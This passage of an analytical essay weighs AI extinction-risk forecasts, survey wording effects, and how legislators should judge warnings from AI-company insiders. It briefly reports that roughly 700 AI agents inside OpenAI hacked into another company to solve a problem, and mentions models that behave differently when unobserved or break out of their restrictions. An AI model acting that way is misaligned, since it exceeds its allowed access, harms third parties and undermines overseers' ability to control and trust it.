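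Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, and it reported the results in 2023. Some participants were specialists in particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. They had financial incentives to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither group materially changed the other's views.

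The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer new questions every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. It asked for separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant ("slow progress") and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks ("rapid progress"). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

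| Who answered | When | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
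| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

The medians hide wide disagreement within each group. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't tell from zero on the published graph. These disagreements remained after participants had spent months on the question and heard each other's best arguments.

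In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Answering one of the most important near-term questions they identified would narrow that gap by only about one point. Much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go badly wrong, since their estimates were closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time (which could include a collapse in population or wellbeing), and the concerned group gave 40%.

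### Whose forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than either group had expected.

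In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted. In spring 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

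These errors don't refute the low estimates, because someone who underestimates how fast AI improves may still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe. But the panel's median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If progress keeps exceeding the panel's expectations, its estimate should rise from 2% towards 10%.

### How wording moves the answers

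The largest effect on record on these estimates came from the answer format. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The size of the difference surprised the institute's staff, but they expected tournament participants to be less susceptible, since superforecasters are used to thinking in both formats and most of the experts already had opinions.

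Researchers' estimates can also be inconsistent. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events are similar enough that a 56-year gap is hard to explain, and the survey team said the reason was unclear.

Answers to the extinction question have been steadier. In 2023 AI Impacts used four versions of it, three of which produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. But every version asked about something like extinction, which may itself lead people to treat it as a serious possibility. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what kept them up at night. Portfolio reports that in what appears to be the same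 survey, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The findings are compatible, since a researcher can think there's a 10% chance of disaster in some distant decade and still worry more about disinformation this year. But quoting only one of them to a legislature would badly mislead it.

Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked a self-selected audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began. The median answer was about 50%.

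The studies also define "catastrophe" differently. The expert panel's question counted only deaths, so a respondent who expected AI to take permanent control while leaving most people alive should have answered "no catastrophe" there but given AI Impacts a high number. At the other extreme, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, classed anything that caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as "catastrophic", so an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

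### What a probability means when an event has never happened

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check how often it rained on similar days. Nobody can do this for extinction, so Hubinger's estimate can only reflect how confident he is. If he means it, he thinks extinction by 2036 is at least as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten, and he should act accordingly.

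Such a number is open to some criticism even though nobody can check it against events. Hubinger couldn't consistently keep his 10% if he also thought that only superintelligence could kill everyone and that it had a 5% chance of arriving by 2036. Khlaaf, who said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, is right that no experiment could refute "10%". But experiments can test many of the beliefs behind it, such as whether models behave differently when they think nobody is watching. Harford describes a new project in which AI forecasters predict smaller losses from AI as well, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people will be able to observe those and may learn from them about the larger risks. (The same forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 5% by 2050.)

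A single number also hides how firmly somebody holds it. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 0.1%, 1% or 30%, depending on which of three equally plausible theories is true. Her average is about 10%, but her median is 1%. She could honestly give either figure, and neither would show that she thinks the risk could be negligible or very large. Bates made this point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, about forecasts whose inputs vary by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, but he preferred to present the whole distribution because "means are misleading".

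The average is the right figure for a simple bet, but a regulator also needs to know how much the answer could change with more evidence, which a range shows better. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. They could, for example, ask for the lowest and highest figures an expert would take seriously. If a regulator's limit is 1% and an expert's range is 2% to 30%, the expert's advice is that the system exceeds the limit. If the range is 0.1% to 30%, the expert can't say whether the system meets the limit, and the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

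### Whether bad numbers help either side

The possibility that the estimates are a hundred times too high leaves the risk unknown and doesn't show that it is small. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides of the argument. They had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about the same unprecedented event. They had also recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

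Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons that forecasts might be too high. They explain in a footnote that advocates are using high estimates to justify limits on freedom, and that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric".

Much of their argument depends on that footnote. They apply the courts' default rule that whoever wants a change must justify it. Advocates of affirmative safety want to replace that rule for AI. Unreliable estimates hurt whichever side has to prove its case, but a legislature can't use their unreliability to decide which side that should be.

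Advocates can therefore use an estimate they don't trust. If the head of alignment research at a frontier developer can't defend any particular number, the developer presumably lacks the evidence to show that its future systems will be safe. If specialists and superforecasters still differ by a factor of eight after four months of debate, nobody else has that evidence either. An aircraft maker whose engineers disagreed this much about the chance of a crash would have to test more before its planes carried passengers. On this view, a lawmaker needs to believe only that nobody can show the risk is acceptably low, not that it is 10%.

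If being unable to rule out disaster were enough to shift the burden of proof, almost any feared technology would need a licence. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions that pollution, overpopulation and resource depletion would destroy civilisation. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals commonly believed that coal would run out and industrial society would collapse. The failure of past predictions is weaker evidence against extinction than it looks, since nobody would be around to record a correct one. But many of those predictions were of famine or collapse, which some people would have survived, so this problem does not apply to them.

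Advocates therefore need a threshold of evidence for shifting the burden. Given the coal scare, expert worry alone is a poor threshold, and observed steps towards the harm are a better one. The L.A. Times reported that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This was very far from extinction, but the AI systems did pursue a goal by dangerous means. With a threshold like this, the decision to shift the burden would depend mostly on incidents and test results, and much less on p(doom).

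### The lowest figure the evidence supports

The surveys measure opinion, so they don't set a minimum for the risk itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters may be vastly overestimating it. Of these groups of experts and forecasters, the superforecasters gave the lowest median for extinction, 0.38% by 2100, or about 1 in 260. They also underestimated AI progress the most. For eight billion people, a 0.38% risk means 30 million deaths on average. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against letting this kind of multiplication drive policy, because with stakes this large even an invented probability of 1% seems to justify drastic measures.

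The insiders' statements don't raise that minimum much. The insiders disagree widely, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50% and 70% from other current and former lab researchers, under different assumptions. The surveys don't support Hubinger's timing either. Even with rapid progress, the expert panel's median probability that more than a tenth of humanity dies is 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, whereas he gives a probability of more than 10% that everyone dies by about 2036. The latest AI Impacts survey has a median of 10%, but that figure has no deadline and includes disempowerment.

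Even unanimous agreement on 10% would need careful interpretation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement adds very little evidence beyond the opinions in that writing.

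These surveys could not justify a law that applied only where the risk of extinction was at least 10%. They would better support a law that required developers to show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, because the median forecaster in even the most sceptical group puts it at 38 times that level. Believing the estimates doesn't settle the choice of law. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said faster development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% said slower development would.

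## How to weigh experts who have a stake in the answer

Most legislators can't assess the technical evidence about AI, so they have to decide whom to believe. The people who know the most about frontier models usually earn their living from them. In the philosophy paper *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree.

Goldman argued that a novice can have good reasons to trust or distrust an expert without understanding the subject, though some philosophers thought such trust had to be blind. If you sat in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby described the passing traffic, you would probably believe him. If you then opened your eyes and saw that he was wearing a blindfold, you would stop believing him, even if you knew nothing about the cars that had already gone by.

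Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- The experts' arguments. A novice can't check most of the technical claims but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that a quick, polished manner can come from coaching.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Other people's appraisals of the experts, including degrees and professional qualifications.
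- The experts' interests and biases.
- Their track records, which may be the best evidence of all. Ordinary people can't predict an eclipse, but they can see whether an astronomer's prediction came true.

*Expertise and public policy*, a guide from the Australian Parliament's library, gives policy makers almost the same list, phrased as questions to ask when they can't judge the technical claims themselves.

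In discussing experts' interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies choose to sponsor studies of their better drugs. But a reader who knows these figures should give little weight to a favourable company study and pay close attention to an unfavourable one.

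Experts with a stake in the answer can mislead people without lying, because bias can distort what they sincerely believe. Goldman worried more about bias shared by a whole field than about one expert's bias, because a novice can't detect it by asking a second expert. A research community competing for money might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders. Critics of AI companies suspect similar exaggeration when insiders describe their own technology as powerful enough to end the world.

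### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an adviser with a stake in a decision can credibly tell the person making it. The adviser knows something that the listener doesn't, and the listener's decision affects them both. Economists call such communication cheap talk if the adviser gives up nothing by making a claim and the listener can't check it.

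Suppose an adviser knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator considers every level equally likely and wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, but the adviser always wants them 10 points stricter. If the regulator believed the adviser's numbers, the adviser would say 50 when the truth was 40. If the regulator knew this and subtracted 10, the adviser would add 20 instead, and the regulator would soon have no reason to believe any exact number.

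The expert can still credibly say "low" or "high". Suppose he and the regulator both understand that "low" means below 30. She then assumes about 15, the middle of that range, when he says "low", and about 65 when he says "high". If the true level is 30, he wants rules at 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Below 30 he prefers the result of saying "low", and above 30 he prefers the result of saying "high", so he has no reason to lie.

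With a bias of 1 point instead of 10, he could credibly distinguish up to seven levels. With a bias of 25 points or more, he couldn't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that advice can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof of one of their theorems.) According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser can reveal everything if he shares the listener's interests, but nothing useful if his interests are exactly opposed.

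The model is a reason to read insiders' percentages as rough categories. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Amodei's old figure of 25% may both mean little more than "high", even if both men chose their numbers carefully. The model also assumes the listener knows which way the adviser leans and by how much. People disagree about whether warnings help or hurt an AI company, so a legislator may not know how to correct for an insider's bias.

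Real warnings aren't always cheap talk, though. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, describes a continuum from cheap talk to statements that listeners can verify, where the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A p(doom) is close to the cheap-talk end, since nobody can check it. Coxon's warning is further from that end because he gave up his job. A developer's test results could be close to the verifiable end if outsiders could repeat the tests.

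### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

An adviser's bias can make some of his advice more valuable. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a perfectly rational decision-maker may do better by consulting a biased source than a neutral one.

To see why, imagine a minister who has to approve or reject a new reactor design. She thinks there is a 15% chance that it is unsafe, and she will reject it only if that chance rises above 50%. A neutral engineer would object to 80% of unsafe designs and 20% of safe ones. A nuclear enthusiast would object to only 40% of unsafe designs and 5% of safe ones. (All of these numbers are invented.)

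The neutral engineer's objection is four times as likely if the design is unsafe as if it is safe, so it would raise the minister's estimate from 15% to about 41%. She would still approve the reactor, so asking him could not change her decision. The enthusiast's objection is eight times as likely if the design is unsafe, so it would raise her estimate to about 59%, and she would reject the reactor.

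The enthusiast's approval, on the other hand, is weak evidence, since he approves 60% of unsafe designs. It would lower the minister's estimate only from 15% to 10%. A biased adviser is therefore useful mainly when he says something unexpected. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy, where a surprising recommendation can alert leaders to dangers that voters would later blame them for.

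Politicians can benefit from the same effect. Cukierman and Tommasi's *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998) considers why hawks such as Richard Nixon and Menachem Begin sometimes take the big steps towards peace. Politicians know more than voters about whether circumstances favour peace. If a dove proposes it, voters can't tell whether circumstances favour it or she would have proposed it anyway. A hawk's proposal is better evidence that they do. They found conditions under which a governing party gains more votes the less typical its policy is for that party.

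The effect is weaker if voters aren't sure that the hawk really is one, and it also depends on the kind of disagreement. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguished issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, where they can't. A surprising messenger can inform people about the facts without making them want the same things. An insider's warning might persuade a legislator that the risk from AI is 10%, but she would still have to decide whether that risk is worth taking for the sake of faster medical research.

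Other things equal, an AI insider's warning is stronger evidence when it is not what that person would be expected to say, just as Nixon's opening to China was more persuasive because he was a known anticommunist. An executive whose company needs investors might be expected to play down the danger. But Hubinger leads alignment research, a field that attracts people who are already worried about AI, so his warning is less surprising than the same warning from a head of sales would be.

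### How listeners react to surprising speakers

Psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken ran a more detailed experiment in 1978, described in Wood's master's thesis that year, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small western town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal radically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the description to keep participants neutral at the start. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the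 environment.

The researchers told some participants that the lawyer had previously worked with industry, and others that he had worked with environmentalists. They told some that he was speaking to company workers, and others that his audience was environmentalists and businesspeople who relied on tourism. He was more persuasive when the speech went against his background or his audience's opinions.

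When a speaker took the side that his background predicted, study participants thought he was sincere but had a biased view of the facts. When he told his audience what it wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. Both problems could affect AI insiders. A researcher who has spent ten years among people worried about AI may be honest and still have a biased view. An executive may adjust his account to suit investors one day and senators the next. A legislator who concludes that a speaker is sincere still doesn't know whether the speaker's view is biased.

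Wood noted that other researchers had not always found the effect. She also predicted that listeners will think a position biased, whatever the speaker's background, if it is very far from their own. "AI could kill everyone" is a very extreme position to someone who has never taken the idea seriously. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) likewise found in two experiments that a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive or no different, and that the audience's initial opinion seemed to matter.

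These experiments measured how people react, which may differ from how they should react. Advertisers exploit people's trust in speakers who appear to have no stake. According to a social psychology textbook from Macmillan, agencies pay writers to pose as delighted customers online, and the writers sometimes make typing errors on purpose.

### How far a warning should move a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change someone's mind. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that building superintelligence with today's methods would probably end in catastrophe. Her odds that the danger is real are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When an insider warns her, she should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

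If the insider is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, her odds become 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%. If the insider is twelve times as likely, they become 12 to 19, or about 39%. In each row of this table, the insider has a 60% chance of warning if the danger is real.

| Chance of warning if the danger isn't real | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
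| 60% | 1 | 5% |
| 30% | 2 | About 10% |
| 5% | 12 | About 39% |
| 1% | 60 | About 76% |

The weight of an insider's warning depends mostly on how often the insider would warn if the danger were not real. The chance of a warning when the danger is real can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 60% would increase the likelihood ratio by two-thirds at most. Lowering the chance of a false alarm from 30% to 5% makes the ratio six times as large. A legislator therefore has to ask whether the insider is honest and well informed, and also whether the insider would have said the same thing if AI were going to turn out fine.

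The legislator's 39% is her confidence that the danger is real, not her p(doom). If she thinks the chance of catastrophe once somebody builds superintelligence is 60% when the danger is real and negligible otherwise, her overall estimate of that chance is 39% of 60%, or about 23%.

If the ratio is less than 1, the warning should make her less worried. Some voters think better of a candidate they like after hearing something bad about him, and *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows how this seemingly irrational response can arise in a model of rational decision-making. She might similarly believe that AI companies talk about doom when they want attention and go quiet when they find a real problem. If she thinks a warning is half as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing one should lower her estimate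 of the probability of danger from 5% to about 2.6%.

Legislators also need to consider how the warning reached them. If a company has 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of publicly predicting disaster even when nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one will do so is above 99.9%. Learning only that "an insider" has warned is then almost no evidence of danger. Legislators can learn much more from how many people warned and how senior they were.

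She should also treat silence as evidence. If an insider had a 60% chance of warning if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it weren't, his silence should lower her belief from 5% to about 3%. This assumes he feels free to speak, and an employee who fears for his job might keep quiet either way.

### What AI insiders are expert in

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can use that knowledge to answer new questions about it. Insiders at frontier developers are experts in building AI systems. They see models before release and read internal test results, which outsiders often can't. Like the engineers in Goldman's example who landed a spacecraft on the moon, they have succeeded at something that nobody achieves by lucky guessing.

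A p(doom) also depends on questions that have little to do with building AI. Anyone who gives one has to estimate whether rival companies would stop if something went wrong, how quickly governments would respond, and whether a hostile AI system could kill everyone. Training models gives an engineer no special knowledge of how governments behave in emergencies or how populations survive disasters. Her qualifications and her colleagues' respect are evidence only of her skill in machine learning.

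In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from empirical studies that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. That seems too pessimistic about questions close to an expert's work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the specialists forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though they did not do better overall.

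A legislator can therefore give different weights to different statements by the same person. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction, and he also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He leads alignment research there, so he is in an excellent position to know whether a plan exists. His statement that there isn't one deserves far more weight than his extinction estimate, even though the estimate got the headlines. Anthropic could also refute the statement by publishing a plan. The statement bears directly on affirmative safety, since a company without such a plan could hardly show that a superintelligent system would be safe.

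Hubinger's reassurance that current models pose low risk also falls within his expertise. But a company would be expected to say this about products it already sells, so legislators should want more evidence for it from outside the company.

Independent academics have less to gain from their answers, but they usually know less about unreleased models. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one who shares her aims, or both. She may do best to dismiss the adviser who shares her aims, because this can keep the better-informed one truthful. If his bias grows large enough, she replaces him. A legislature could also give independent experts access to the developers' test results, so that they would be better informed without becoming more biased.

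### People who already believed

Someone who thinks AI is overhyped is less likely to spend a career building it, so the staff of a frontier developer consists mostly of people who already considered AI momentous. This makes them more likely to warn of danger even if it isn't real.

An invented example shows how much self-selection could matter. Suppose 60% of all AI researchers would be very worried if the danger were real, and 20% would be if it weren't. Learning that a randomly chosen researcher is worried would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 5% belief in the danger to about 14%. Now suppose worried researchers are five times as likely as others to join a particular company because it emphasises safety. About 88% of its staff would be worried if the danger were real, and 56% if it weren't. Learning that a randomly chosen employee is worried would then have a likelihood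 ratio of only about 1.6, which would raise the 5% belief to about 8%.

Selection can also favor people who are optimistic about safety. People convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and some who become convinced after joining will leave, as Coxon did. The remaining staff may then be more optimistic than people who considered joining and declined. If insiders are biased, they probably overestimate how important AI will be, but it is less clear that they overestimate the danger.

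One way to limit the problem is to look at what people thought before they had inside knowledge. Legg gave his range in 2011, long before DeepMind had anything like today's models, and Altman gave his warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Both were responding to arguments that anyone could read at the time, so a legislator who has already considered those arguments should hardly change her mind on learning that Legg and Altman found them persuasive.

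### Witnesses who share sources

Agreement among the many insiders who have given warnings counts only to the extent that they reached it separately. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right 70% of the time, so is every follower, but hearing from a thousand of them tells you no more than hearing from him.

He then shows that the followers' agreement can be worthless even if they are less slavish. When two people agree, you multiply the likelihood ratio for the first person's opinion by the ratio for the second person's, given the first. Suppose Ben agrees with Anna 80% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. The ratio for his agreement is 80% divided by 80%, or 1, so it adds nothing. It would still add nothing if he agreed only 40% of the time, as long as he was no more likely to agree when she was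 right.

Suppose a legislator thinks a danger is 5% likely, and then five insiders warn of it. Each warning alone would have a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it would double her odds. If the insiders reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 32 and her estimate should rise to about 63%. If four of them are just repeating the fifth, it should rise to about 10%. If each of those four adds a little evidence, with a ratio of 1.2, it should rise to about 18%.

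AI insiders have read many of the same arguments and told each other their p(doom)s for years. Amodei, Musk and Christiano were all part of OpenAI in its early years. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company, and Hubinger's post was a response to Coxon's. The leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction all endorsed a sentence someone else had written.

Hubinger's agreement still counts as evidence, because Goldman gives weight to agreement from someone who has listened to a colleague's reasons, looked for objections the colleague missed and found that they fail. The test is whether that person would have disagreed if the colleague had been wrong. Hubinger knows the technical problems well enough to have spotted a bad argument, and he had a reason to point it out, since the warning embarrassed his employer.

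Sceptics of AI risk also borrow arguments from one another, so legislators shouldn't decide the question by counting the experts on each side. Goldman points out that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. An engineer who joined a company expecting no trouble, and changed her mind after a test she designed herself, could reasonably count for more than twenty colleagues who were worried before they joined.

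## Whether the warnings are hype or strategy

An insider's warning is poor evidence of danger if he would have given it even if there were no danger. Some critics of AI companies think this is true of the companies' warnings, because talk of catastrophe is good for business. They disagree about whether it helps by advertising the technology, bringing in rules that keep out smaller rivals, attracting staff and customers, or drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Legislators can test each explanation against the record of which companies have warned, when they did so and how they behaved afterwards.

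### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the 27-year-old British mathematician who set off the September debate, won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a teenager, according to *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. He spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He left Anthropic after four months.

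On 8 September, Coxon wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

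Hubinger endorsed the post that night and added his estimate. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thinks the best anyone can do so far is "nudge AIs towards better behavior", which falls well short of dependable alignment.

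More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, by the count of Fortune (2026). This time the post had over 115 million views within a day. The timing also looked suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering in June and was reportedly aiming to list by mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", Axios reported. A Swedish columnist, in Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, had no doubt that it was a sales pitch, and thought the precision of the 10% figure was what made it sell. (Hubinger had written "more than 10%", which isn't very precise.)

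David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued on the *All-In* podcast that the publicity was well organised. In *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that takes his side, amuse reports that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that three policy advocates shared the post within 15 minutes. According to amuse, two of the advocates work for groups that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn has recommended for grants, and Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021.

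Coxon had given the Journal an interview, which explains how the paper knew. Anyone who wants the public to hear a warning might plan it this way, and the newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The shared funding does matter when counting independent voices. Sacks made a stronger point when he asked what Coxon had revealed. Coxon revealed no internal documents or hidden incidents, and when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." Legislators should weigh his warning as a forecast of what competition would do to the company.

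Coxon also had little to gain from Anthropic's share price. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he could benefit if talk of doom raises the value of every leading AI company. But soon afterwards Sam Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Coxon's post may have had little to do with this, since Nolan had already reported that the listing was slipping towards 2027.

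### Advertising the product's power

Lee Vinsel, a researcher at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger. On this view, a machine powerful enough to kill everyone must also be worth an enormous investment. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, critics of the industry, likewise wrote of "end-of-humanity hype" in *Scientific American*.

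According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, said that companies may be unintentionally showing off when they describe models breaking out of their restrictions, because nobody would fear losing control of a weak model. Investors would normally value a company less for such a risk, but she thought they might value it more in the current market.

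If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, the heads of the biggest technology companies would have reason to make them often, but when the journalist Garrison Lovely checked in late 2024 for The Obsolete Newsletter, Elon Musk was the only one who had explicitly said that AI could cause human extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, each worth over a trillion dollars. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, had grown in market value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving.

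Mark Zuckerberg apparently thought such talk was bad for business. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI.

The start-ups' leaders became more cheerful as they raised more money. By November 2023, Altman was saying he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his best-known essay of 2024 didn't mention the possibility. In October 2024, Dario Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". This weakens one possible defense of the hype theory, that start-ups have to sell investors a story about the future while Nvidia and Microsoft have profits to show.

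OpenAI began as a safety organisation, and one of Lovely's readers thought Altman's behaviour was consistent with using fear to win funding and support, then dropping it once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that some people had exploited these fears, but he guessed that Altman believed what he said in 2015. The reader's account is the best version of the hype theory for those years, and Altman's statements alone can't refute it.

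It fits Amodei less well. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) points to a 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013, before Amodei worked in technology, in which he discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be persuaded to cooperate as more of them joined the field. An adviser he hired that year presented OpenAI's executives with ideas for averting an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" At least one of the company's leaders apparently didn't see safety as a way to raise money.

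Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the latest AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents were academics and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. To show that outsiders are equally worried, he would need to compare answers by employer. But the survey's median estimate of 10% does show that many people with no AI shares to sell are also worried.

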